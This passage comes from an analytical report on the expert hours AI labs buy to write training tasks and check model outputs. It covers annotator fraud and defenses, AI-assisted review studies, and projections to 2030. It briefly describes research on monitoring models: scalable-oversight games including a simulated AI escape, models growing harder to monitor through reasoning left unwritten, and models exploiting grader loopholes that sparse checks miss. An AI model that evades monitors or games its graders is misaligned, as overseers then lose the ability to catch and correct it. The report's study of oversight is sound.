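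The worker behind a rented account may be good at the job, but the lab doesn't know who it is and can't assume that separate accounts belong to separate people. One man told the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which he ran with a team. If a lab pays for three independent grades and all three accounts belong to such a team, the grades may reflect one person's opinion. Xu and Malkin saw a possible sign of the same problem on MTurk, where 41% of participants in the main survey came from closely related internet addresses.

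Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. It didn't directly answer whether it can be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work.

### Padded time

Padding is the hardest loss to measure because recorded time can be too low or too high. Some of Mercor's contractors work off the clock to meet a target, while others could leave the clock running. The effect on q also depends on how the expert spent the hour. An expert who works for 50 minutes and bills for 60 has delivered 83% of a usable hour. If the expert has a chatbot write the grade in ten minutes and bills for the full hour, the usable share is zero, because even those ten minutes produced no human judgment.

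Hourly pay encourages annotators to work slowly, while pay per task encourages them to rush. According to Cox, reviewers on the OpenAI projects treat very fast work as a sign of AI use. But speed is weak evidence. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance.

### What the defenses catch and cost

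Identity checks confirm that a person exists, but they do little to stop that person from lending out a genuine account. In AlgorithmWatch's test, a man with a Kenyan phone number started to open an Outlier account using a reporter's Spanish number and a proxy that made him appear to be connecting from a home in Spain. The system sent a confirmation code and prompted him for photo ID, which a willing Spanish partner could have uploaded.

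Interviews test knowledge as well as identity. According to Contrary Research, Mercor's applicants have a 20-minute video interview with an AI agent, and those selected for a project go through identity and background checks. The interview costs Mercor little because software conducts it, but 100,000 interviews take about 33,000 hours of applicants' time. Applicants can retake the interview up to three times. If an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, four attempts give a 59% chance of passing at least once. Contractors who pass honestly can still use a chatbot for their work afterwards.

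Companies can monitor annotators as they work. Outsource Accelerator reports that Mercor's time-tracking software is meant to stop contractors from using AI to critique AI, though software that monitors one computer can't detect AI use on a phone. The signals that monitoring records also need careful interpretation. Xu and Malkin found that frequent switching between browser tabs identified suspected AI users with 79.9% accuracy, but flagging nobody would have been 77% accurate, because only 46 of the 199 participants were suspects.

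Blocking copy and paste had mixed results. On MTurk, estimated AI use fell from 84% to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Another 13.7% had no keystroke data, probably because participants had tampered with the survey's code. Asking participants not to use AI may be the easiest defense. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific users they asked, compared with four of the 50 they didn't ask, but the samples are too small to show that the request made the difference.

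Text detectors have a poor record. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognized only six of ten ChatGPT summaries in the 2023 study, and OpenAI's own detector at the time caught 26% of AI-written text. The classifier that Veselovsky and colleagues built did far better, but only on one narrow task for which they had older human answers. One OpenAI project now forbids its reviewers to use detectors because "they are not reliable", and instructs them to judge the overall pattern instead. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Xu and Malkin's two raters cleared 11 participants who had admitted using AI or been flagged in the logs, and suspected six others. When an expert only chooses between two answers, there is no text to examine.

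The remaining option is to compare the expert's answers with other answers. A second expert can judge the same item, which doubles the price to $276. If 30% of judgments are copied at random, exactly one judgment is copied in 42% of pairs and both are copied in 9%. When both are copied, they will usually agree and look fine. Disagreement is also weak evidence of cheating, because GDPval's honest experts disagreed 29% of the time.

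Planted questions have known answers, so each one tests an annotator without a second expert to check the answers. Xu and Malkin's survey included an ordinary comprehension question, which 32.6% of suspected AI users and 9.1% of other respondents got wrong. The table applies those rates to 1,000 annotators.

| Share who secretly use AI | AI users caught | Honest people flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
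|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 26 | 84 | 76% |
| 30% | 98 | 64 | 39% |
| 84% | 273 | 15 | 5% |

Asking more questions helps. At 30%, asking three and flagging anyone who misses at least two would catch 75 AI users and only 16 honest people, if the mistakes are independent. But three one-hour planted tasks cost about $415 per expert, not counting the time to write them, and chatbots have to get the questions wrong. The leading models all answered Xu and Malkin's question correctly, and the AI users who missed it had probably clicked through the multiple-choice part themselves without reading.

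Questions without a right answer can be more revealing. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other participants. A lab could similarly use a legal task on which the popular chatbots all make the same odd mistake, but it would have to find new tasks with every chatbot release.

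The value of these measures depends on how much they raise q, the usable share of paid hours. If prevention raises q from q₁ to q₂ and an hour costs P, the lab can spend up to P·(q₂/q₁ − 1) more per paid hour without losing money. Raising q from 70% to 90% is worth about $39 on a $138 hour, or 17 minutes of another expert's time. Detection alone doesn't raise q, since the lab still has to replace the hours it throws away.

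### Honest workers who get caught

In the table's first row, a lab that dismissed everybody who missed the question would lose 84 honest people to remove 26 cheats. If each replacement needs 60 hours of paid training, as in the earlier example, training them would cost about $700,000.

Enforcement can also hurt workers. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, someone who compared AI answers for Outlier says they earned $20 to $30, but were then suspended for an unexplained policy breach and received nothing. Outlier replied but wouldn't answer specific questions. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale kept lists of contractors it considered cheats in documents that anyone could open, and that other files named people it had "mistakenly banned".

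Stricter identity checks have a similar side effect. *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026) describes how Outlier froze thousands of accounts after TikTok videos taught Nigerians to get around its location limits. The freeze also locked out annotators who had worked there quietly for months. They had broken the location rule, but that is not evidence about the quality of their work.

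Reviewers on the OpenAI project are not allowed to tell contractors why they suspect them of using AI, because that would show cheaters what to hide. This makes wrongful accusations hard to contest. An honest contractor suspected because of em dashes, for example, would not know what to rebut.

### When a model is graded by something like itself

Careless work wastes a lab's money, and work copied from a chatbot can also mislead the lab. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes picked answers at random, or deliberately chose the worst one as sabotage. Random choices largely cancel out across hundreds of raters, but copied ones don't, because chatbots tend to give similar answers. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the average similarity in meaning was 0.54 among suspected AI responses and 0.35 among human ones.

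Suppose a model writes a tax memo that applies the wrong rule, and the accountant paid to check it asks a chatbot whether it is correct. If the chatbot was trained on similar text, it may make the same error and approve the memo. The lab then rewards the model for the error and records that an expert approved the memo.

Annotators who copy a chatbot's grades can also make an automatic grader seem to agree with experts more than it does. In GDPval, the automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If 30% of the "human" grades had come from a chatbot that agreed with the automatic grader 95% of the time, the grader's measured agreement would have risen to 0.7 × 66% + 0.3 × 95%, or about 75%. Because that is higher than the agreement between experts, the lab might conclude that it no longer needs them.

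### Where permitted help ends

Experts also use AI with the lab's knowledge. Mercor's professionals tried their APEX-Agents drafts on current models, and annotators for the video project CHAI correct AI-written captions. But reviewers on the OpenAI project are not allowed to use even Grammarly or AI translation. A contractor who moves between such projects can break the new project's rules by using AI as the previous project required.

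In principle, the test is whether the expert makes the judgment the lab is paying for. A lawyer passes if she uses a model to find a clause but decides for herself whether it is enforceable. When the vendor's own tool proposes grades, an expert who accepts them all without reading the work breaks no rule but produces the same data as one who secretly pastes from a chatbot, so those hours shouldn't count toward q either. With its own tool, though, the vendor can log each proposed grade, see how often the expert changes it, and insert a few wrong ones to check whether the expert is reading the work.

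## Whether AI assistance cuts expert hours faster than tasks grow

AI can already help experts check its work, for example by pointing out a suspicious clause or finding the page that supports a figure. But at METR's estimated pace, the length of the tasks that models can do grows 6.9-fold a year, and checking time grows with it. Expert hours per judgment fall only if AI help saves more time each year than the longer tasks add.

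### The break-even rate

Suppose task length grows by a factor of G each year, and better AI help cuts checking time by a share r each year. Checking time a year from now is then (1 − r)·G^β times what it is today, so it falls only if:

r > 1 − 1/G^β

If G is 6.9, AI assistance must cut checking time by about 62% a year to offset task growth when β is 0.5, and by about 86% when β is 1. At tenfold growth, the pace in METR's November update, the required cuts are 68% and 90%.

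New savings are also needed each year, because tasks keep getting longer and a tool that halves checking time this year doesn't halve it again next year. The table shows the share of unassisted checking time an expert can spend if hours per judgment are to stay level at 6.9-fold growth in task length.

| After | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 38% | 14% |
| Two years | 14% | 2.1% |
| Three years | 5.5% | 0.3% |

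After three years with a β of 1, the expert would have 11 seconds for every hour that checking would otherwise take.

AI assistance can't keep cutting expert hours as fast as tasks grow if an expert still has to check the output, because the checking time limits the saving. Suppose a lawyer needs ten minutes to write a rubric criterion and four minutes to check one that a model has drafted. If half the drafts are right and she rewrites the rest, each criterion takes nine minutes on average, a saving of 10%. If 90% are right, it takes five minutes. Even if every draft is right, she still spends four minutes checking each one, so the saving is 60%. To save more, the lab has to accept some drafts without having her read them.

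In the formula h = a·T^β, most AI assistance lowers the constant a. Assistance that lowers β is more valuable because expert hours then rise more slowly as tasks grow. If β fell from 1 to 0.25, the saving needed to break even would drop from 86% to 38% a year.

### What each kind of help leaves to the expert

| Kind of help | What models do | What the expert still does |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | List possible flaws | Decides which are real and looks for others |
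| Summary with pointers | Condense the work and cite the passages behind each point | Reads the passages and applies the professional standard |
| Automatic grader with an audit | Score every output | Judges a sample, or the cases where the grader is unsure |
| Debate | Argue for opposite verdicts | Reads the arguments and picks a winner |
| Splitting the task | Divide the work into parts and check some of them | Checks the other parts and whether they all fit together |

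Some projects use experts as critics. Cen and colleagues, for example, have annotators criticize a model's caption, and the model then rewrites it.

Splitting saves nothing by itself. If an expert divides a task into n equal parts and checks them all, the total checking time is:

n × a·(T/n)^β = n^(1−β) × a·T^β

With a β of 1, checking all the parts of a split task takes as long as checking the whole task. With a β of 0.5, splitting a task into 16 parts quadruples the time. The expert saves time only by skipping parts that software or a model has already checked. With the same β of 0.5, checking two of the 16 parts would take half as long as checking the whole task. But the expert would miss any errors in the other 14, as well as errors that no single part contains, such as two clauses that contradict each other.

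The number of judgments needed to audit an automatic grader doesn't have to rise with the number of outputs it scores. Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes roughly 384 judgments, whether the grader has scored ten thousand outputs or ten million. At 1.8 hours each, the time for a first grading in GDPval, those judgments would take about 690 hours. A year of 6.9-fold task growth would raise the total to about 4,800 hours if β is 1.

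Choosing the audited items carefully helps a little. Unell and colleagues selected a sample on which the grader agreed with other models about as much as it did on the full set. This cut the number of human labels they needed to measure the grader's reliability by 32.5%, a reduction a lab can make only once.

### OpenAI's critique experiments

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to list every flaw they could find in short summaries. Some also saw eight critiques written by a model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws but took slightly longer, because they had more to write down. When a summary contained a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, people with critiques caught it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them.

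The critiques could reduce the number of judges needed, although they didn't reduce the hours per judgment. Two unassisted readers who each catch 27% of planted flaws would together catch 1 − 0.73², or 47%, if they miss flaws independently. One assisted reader does about as well, so a lab that wants this level of detection could roughly halve its hours.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took about 50 minutes to review one answer. They wrote more complete reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. CriticGPT by itself was just as thorough as the assisted contractors but invented more bugs, so the contractors contributed mainly by deleting false alarms.

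The critiques didn't help much with problems the contractors found hard. In one experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming contest problem, one right and one wrong. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code, and an early critic model made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic had too little computing time, because they had sampled many attempts to find a correct solution but only one critique of each.

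### Studies of speed and accuracy

Recent experiments have measured both speed and accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant never answered the lawsuit. A reviewer has to search about 55 pages of filings to see whether the case meets seven legal requirements. Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training. In half the reviews, students saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the filings.

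Students with AI help took 25.9% less time per requirement, and their accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%. They saved around 30% of their time on requirements that involved searching for a date, an address or an amount. They saved 18% on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, but that saving could have been due to chance. The students were new to this work, so experienced court staff may gain less.

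Pointers to evidence seem to help more than summaries. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier trial with 206 law students in which highlighting relevant passages cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

Building such an assistant also takes expert time. To test theirs, Worledge and colleagues had research assistants label 188 cases three times each, at 14 minutes a time, or about 130 hours in total. The assistant saved the students about 1.5 minutes per case, so it would have to process about 5,300 cases to recover those hours. The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year and could recover them in about two months. A lab that keeps replacing its tasks with different, harder ones might never recover the time it spends on testing.

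The largest saving in expert time comes from deciding which cases people need to see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence score was the share of runs that agreed.

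| Who checked the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 least certain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence but not its verdict | 91.3% |

At the study's pace, people needed about 420 hours to rate the full set, but rating only the 280 doubtful cases would take about 61 hours, or 85% less. Accuracy also went up. The raters came from the platform Prolific and had no special skill in fact-checking, so experts might have added more.

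A one-time saving of s offsets task growth for this many years:

years = ln(1/(1 − s)) / (β × ln G)

| Saving | Size | Months offset if β = 0.5 | Months offset if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations with quotations | 26% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Highlighted passages | 30% | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Better choice of items for an audit | 32.5% | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| People see only the doubtful cases | 85% | 24 | 12 |

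Even the largest saving offsets only one to two years of task growth. That saving was measured on sentences that took a couple of minutes to check, and models' confidence estimates may be less reliable on a week-long project. None of these experiments repeated the same test with a newer model a year later, so they don't show whether the savings recur.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR has come closest to measuring a trend, though it timed people doing work rather than checking it. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of METR's first trial, which used AI tools from early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to METR (2026), the developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed,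 with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

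Taken at face value, the returning developers' results imply that the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by 31% between the trials. If the trials were about seven months apart, the ratio fell by roughly 47% a year, less than the 62% needed when β is 0.5. Because the gap is small and the data are poor, the true rate could be above or below 62%. It is less likely to have reached 86%.

### Debate and weaker overseers

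Debate could lower β by narrowing the review of a long piece of work to one disputed point. If two models disagree about a 300-page merger file but agree that the answer depends on one clause, a lawyer can read that clause and decide. According to Jain and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate helps only when the debaters have information the judge lacks. That is usually the case when the judge is an expert who hasn't had time to read the whole file.

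Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games in eleven. At a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game, about what a judge choosing between two sides at random would score. It succeeded only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games, which involved finding hidden flaws in code, exposing a secret opponent and stopping a simulated AI from escaping. Success rates fell further as the gap widened.

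In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge, which is encouraging. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. All the players were models, so the experiment doesn't show how many hours a human judge would save.

### The case for faster savings

Most of these studies used models that are now old. Worledge and colleagues built their assistant on GPT-4.1, from 2025, and it was already more accurate by itself than unassisted students on all seven requirements. It averaged about 93% accuracy across the seven, and students who worked with it added only about one percentage point. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other.

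Models are also getting cheaper to run. The test of CriticGPT on contest problems used one critique per solution, and a lab could now generate hundreds for less than the cost of an expert hour. With extra computing, a model may find flaws that it would miss in a single attempt, though McAleese and colleagues didn't test this on the contest problems.

Better graders could also produce the repeated savings needed to keep up with task growth. A lab that sends 15% of cases to people this year might send 2% next year and 0.3% the year after, which is almost exactly the pace needed when β is 1. At each step, the lab would need a grader whose confidence it can trust.

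The case that AI assistance cuts expert hours faster than tasks grow is strongest for work whose results software can check, such as a formal proof. In his talk at Sequoia Capital, Foody adds some cybersecurity tasks, where one model can attack a system while another defends it. Experts still have to set up a realistic system, but they don't have to grade each attempt. For such work β is close to 0, so even a small yearly saving reduces the hours per judgment.

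### Confident errors and shared blind spots

When people review only the doubtful cases, they miss the AI's confident mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences and 87.7% of the full set. It therefore made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them, more than half, were among the 1,638 sentences that no person would have checked.

Reviewers who do see a case may accept the AI's error. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on the AI when they were shown its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and more leading forms of assistance reduced it. A lab would therefore have to keep testing whether its assistant helps.

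In Worledge and colleagues' study, students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some where unassisted students were right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of the same problem and concludes that judges are hard to help once they have seen an answer from an AI they know is usually right. The habit of trusting such an AI is difficult to break because it is usually sensible.

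An AI assistant that reviewers are allowed to use can share the blind spots of the model being checked, just as a chatbot they use secretly can. If a model makes 100 errors in a set of tax memos, an independent critic might catch 80 of them and one similar to the model only 40. If the accountant reads only the flagged passages, 60 errors get through with the similar critic, compared with 20 with the independent one. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can recognize a bad answer without being able to state what is wrong with it, so a critic's failure to flag a problem is weak evidence that the work is sound.

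Foody estimates that when a frontier model writes criteria for its own mistakes, it gets perhaps half of them right. If he is right, fully automatic rubrics won't work for the hardest tasks, because he says that much noise makes them unusable for training. He thinks an AI copilot still makes experts much more efficient, because they can ask it what happened in an attempt and where it went wrong. He also makes an exception for distillation, where a weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger one creates. Mercor sells human-written rubrics, which gives Foody a reason to put the figure low, and he presents it as a rough guess. But labs also have a strong incentive to stop paying for rubrics that a model could write, and Mercor's sales are growing, which suggests that they haven't been able to.

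### Less written reasoning to check

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it is a quick way to find where a model guessed or took a shortcut, and another model can do most of the reading. But this method is becoming less dependable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report on the same tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some are weakening faster than they expected.

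In one test, models had to solve math problems without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, while earlier models solved only those that take up to about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to improvements in initial training and predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

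An expert who doubts the answer to a 40-minute problem can redo it. Redoing a week-long project isn't practical, so the expert needs some record of why the model made its choices. If the model no longer writes that down, the expert has to work it out from the finished product, which takes longer and may offset some of the time AI assistance saves elsewhere.

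## Estimates of the total expert hours needed

Labs and their vendors probably pay for 50 million to 70 million expert hours a year, the work of 25,000 to 36,000 full-time people. No lab publishes its hours, so this estimate is based on the labs' spending. Counting tasks and rollouts gives a similar total for 2026. For 2030, estimates range from 4 million to 2.6 billion hours under different plausible assumptions.

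### Hours implied by spending

Vendors of human data take in about $7 billion a year, and $10 billion is a reasonable upper estimate once labs' internal work is included. If experts receive 65% of the money and earn $90 an hour, the hours are:

hours = spending × 0.65 / $90

That gives 51 million hours for $7 billion and 72 million for $10 billion. Small changes to the other two inputs widen the range to between 44 million hours ($7 billion at a 60% share and $95 an hour) and 82 million hours ($10 billion at a 70% share and $85 an hour).

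The estimate may be too high because some of the money pays for general annotation, licensed datasets and the work of programmers who clone office software, rather than for expert time. In his talk at Sequoia Capital, Foody also said Mercor had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in datasets that it sells to several customers. If five labs buy the same dataset, Mercor gets paid five times for work that its experts did once. If a quarter of all spending doesn't pay for expert time, the total falls to between 38 million and 54 million hours.

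On the other hand, vendors' revenue leaves out the labs' own staff. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* also notes that labs use their own workers' time on top of the billions they spend on outside data. Five labs with 500 employees each writing and checking tasks full time would add 5 million hours. Many vendors also pay less than Mercor, so the same money buys more hours from them, though fewer of those hours come from specialists.

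Allowing for errors in both directions, a fair range for the total is 35 million to 80 million paid hours. If only 70% of paid hours are usable, as guessed earlier, the central estimates of 51 million and 72 million paid hours fall to 35 million and 51 million usable hours.

Vendor revenue will probably become a worse guide to the oversight of frontier models. About 91% of Mercor's revenue came from makers of foundation models in the first half of 2026, but the company expects their share to fall below a third by 2030, according to Zhidongxi. The rest would come from startups and large companies that want to test or train their own models. Mercor also expects to keep 46% of its revenue as early as next year, so each dollar of revenue would pay for less expert time.

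### Mercor's reported hours and task volumes

Mercor is the only large vendor with published figures for both revenue and hours. The Information put its gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, which implies about 4.4 million expert hours at the same share and wage. Foody claims 2.5 million hours for the second quarter alone.

The two figures fit together because Mercor was growing fast. Sacra estimates its annualized revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025 and $2 billion in June 2026. If revenue grew at a steady rate in between, about 62% of the half-year's total, or $380 million, came in the second quarter. Experts' 65% share of that would be $247 million, or $99 an hour for 2.5 million hours. That is close to the $95 average Foody gave in November 2025. But the revenue and the hours both come from Mercor, so the match shows only that its figures are consistent with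 each other.

Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue has since grown, reaching $3 billion at the end of October, which would pay for about 22 million hours a year. If one vendor accounts for that many hours, the $7 billion figure for the whole industry is probably now too low.

The size of Mercor's network is a poor measure of the hours its experts work. Foody describes more than five million experts "in our network getting paid" to train models. Dividing 2.5 million hours a quarter evenly among them would give each about half an hour. According to Sacra, a little over 30,000 contractors are active in a typical week.

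According to Foody, certain frontier labs "might buy" 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. The table shows what each task could have cost, and how long experts could have spent on it, if such orders had made up all of Mercor's second-quarter business.

| Labs buying 50,000 tasks a month | Tasks in the quarter | Revenue per task | Expert hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | $2,500 | 17 |
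| 2 | 300,000 | $1,300 | 8 |
| 3 | 450,000 | $840 | 6 |

If each task cost $2,000 and took ten hours, as in Foody's examples, one lab's order would come to 1.5 million hours and $300 million a quarter, which Mercor could just about have supplied. Two such orders would have come to 3 million hours and $600 million a quarter, more than Mercor's total hours and dollars. Either only one lab bought on this scale, or most tasks were cheaper and quicker to make than his examples. The second explanation is plausible because Mercor's prices start at $50.

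Orders this large are also far from normal. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. $1 million buys 500 tasks at $2,000 each or 5,000 at $200. Foody was probably describing the largest customers in their busiest months.

### Writing and checking in one training program

A separate estimate comes from counting the training tasks experts would write and the hours each would take. Suppose a lab trains a model on 100,000 tasks that each take an expert ten hours to write, for a total of one million hours. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 18,797 tasks that Americans do at work, and the 29 benchmarks in its index cover only 924 of them. Writing five training tasks for each of the 18,797 would produce about 94,000, close to the 100,000 assumed here.

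Writing 100,000 tasks takes 1 million hours. If the model makes 320 attempts at each task, as Erdil and colleagues assume, the program produces 32 million rollouts. The next table adds the time to check them, assuming one judge spends an hour on each rollout and no hours are wasted.

| Coverage | Rollouts checked per task | Checking hours | Total hours | Cost at $138 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
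| 0.1% | 0.3 | 32,000 | 1.03 million | $142 million |
| 1% | 3.2 | 320,000 | 1.32 million | $182 million |
| 10% | 32 | 3.2 million | 4.2 million | $580 million |
| 100% | 320 | 32 million | 33 million | $4.6 billion |

Checking every rollout is infeasible. It would use about half of the industry's current expert hours on one program, and the total cost would be 19 times the cost of compute, which is $240 million based on Erdil and colleagues' figure of $2,400 per task. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that this is the usual difficulty in supervising AI. People could understand any single action given enough time, but they don't have enough time to study them all.

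At 1% coverage, writing takes three times as long as checking. The two take equal time when coverage is:

c = b / (R × k × h)

R is the number of rollouts per task. As in the original formula, b is writing time, k is the number of judgments per output and h is checking time. If a task takes ten hours to write and has 320 rollouts, and each check takes one hour, writing and checking take equal time when a lab checks 3.1% of outputs. A lab that checks a smaller share saves more time by making tasks quicker to write than by making outputs quicker to check, and the reverse is true for a lab that checks a larger share.

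With 16 rollouts per run instead of 64, the figure in DeepSeek's own paper, experts could check 12.5% of outputs before checking took as long as writing the tasks. However, *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2026) finds that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the compute budget. A lab that buys more chips may therefore have more outputs to check even if it buys no more tasks.

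Whether 1% is enough depends on how often the model uses an exploit and how many tasks the exploit works on. 1% allows about three checks per task. If the model exploits a loophole in half of its attempts at a task, three random checks have an 88% chance of including one of those attempts. The chance falls to 27% if the model exploits the loophole in a tenth of its attempts, and to 3% if it does so in a hundredth. The checks will therefore catch an exploit that works on thousands of tasks at least once, but will probably miss a rare one that is limited to a single grader.

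### Testing each release

Evaluation takes much less expert time than training. Grading one model's work on GDPval's 220 public tasks takes between 2,000 and 3,600 hours. If ten developers each released four models a year, grading all forty would take between 79,000 and 144,000 hours, less than 0.3% of the industry's total.

Labs also run more than one test, and they test unfinished versions of their models. Five tests of this size on four versions of every model would bring the total to between 1.6 million and 2.9 million hours. That is still a small share. This fits with demand at one environment startup, where an employee told Barber and Denain that customers ask for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

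Growth in the number of models won't do much to change this. Epoch AI extrapolates from current trends that around 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed compute thresholds used in regulation by the end of 2028. Grading all 306 once would take about 1.1 million hours.

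Longer tasks could increase the hours needed. The median task in the full GDPval set takes a professional four hours, but Patwardhan and colleagues report that the longest takes 605. If grading a task takes 27% as long as doing it, grading the longest task once would take 163 hours. Grading it nine times for one model would take about 1,500 hours, three-quarters as long as all 1,980 one-hour comparisons on the public tasks.

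### Three projections for 2030

In a rough model of 2026, five labs each obtain 50,000 tasks a month from all their suppliers combined, for a total of 3 million a year. Writing the tasks takes 30 million hours, and checking 1% of the rollouts takes another 9.6 million. If 70% of paid hours are usable, the labs pay for about 57 million hours, which is within the range implied by spending. This agreement is weak evidence because the number of tasks, the writing time and the share of rollouts checked are all guesses, and other combinations would fit equally well.

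The projections adjust this model for longer tasks and better AI assistance:

H = M × (T/10)^β × (1 − S) × (10 + 320c) / 0.7

M is the number of tasks a year, T is their length in hours, and S is the share of expert time that AI assistance saves by 2030. The formula assumes that writing time and checking time both scale with task length by the same exponent, β. It leaves out the expert time needed to test releases, which is smaller.

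| | 2026 | Low, 2030 | Middle, 2030 | High, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 10 hours | 100 hours | 300 hours | 1,000 hours |
| β | Not needed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Time saved by AI | 0% | 85% | 60% | 30% |
| Tasks a year | 3 million | 1 million | 3 million | 5 million |
| Coverage | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| Hours to write one task | 10 | 2.7 | 22 | 221 |
| Paid expert hours | 57 million | 4 million | 124 million | 2.6 billion |
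| Full-time workers | 28,000 | 2,000 | 62,000 | 1.3 million |
| Cost at $138 an hour | $7.8 billion | $0.5 billion | $17 billion | $358 billion |

Foody says that labs mostly don't yet train agents on tasks of more than ten hours, and the longer task lengths are based on his forecast. These lengths are low compared with METR's trend of 6.9-fold growth a year, which would take tasks from ten hours to 1,000 in about two and a half years and past 20,000 by the end of 2030. All three cases therefore assume that the tasks labs pay for lengthen more slowly than the tasks models can do.

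The low case requires models that learn from far fewer examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that once AI systems take over AI research, they will invent a learning method as efficient as a person's. A model would then need no more examples of a job than a human trainee does, and companies could gather them in a few months. But Forethought thinks that data shortages are plausible before then, and that labs may have to build training data for most parts of AI research itself. The low case for 2030 therefore depends on a breakthrough that may come after 2030 or not at all.

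Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view is closer to the high case. Transformer reports that he suspects models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. But on current forecasts, labs couldn't pay for the high case. The $100 billion a year that Depue expects them to spend on data by 2030 would buy about 720 million hours at today's pay and payout share, or 490 million if vendors kept 56% of revenue, as Mercor expects to. Part of the money would also go to licensed archives. If the high assumptions held, labs would have to buy fewer tasks, check less of the output or accept worse graders.

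### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time to its low or high value.

| Assumption | Range | Paid hours | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.25 to 0.75 | 53 million to 290 million | 5.5 |
| Tasks a year | 1 million to 5 million | 41 million to 207 million | 5.0 |
| Time saved by AI | 85% to 30% | 46 million to 217 million | 4.7 |
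| Task length | 100 to 1,000 hours | 72 million to 226 million | 3.2 |
| Coverage | 0.1% to 2% | 97 million to 154 million | 1.6 |

β moves the result most, though its lead over the number of tasks is small and depends on the ranges. A β of 1, which is still reasonable for work that people must judge by hand, would raise the middle case to 679 million hours and its cost to $94 billion, close to Depue's whole forecast. Coverage has the smallest effect only because labs keep it so low. Checking every rollout would raise the middle case 25-fold, to 3.1 billion hours.

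β matters more as tasks get longer. The table below gives the expert hours for writing a single task and checking 1% of its 320 rollouts, without AI assistance or wasted hours.

| Task length | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
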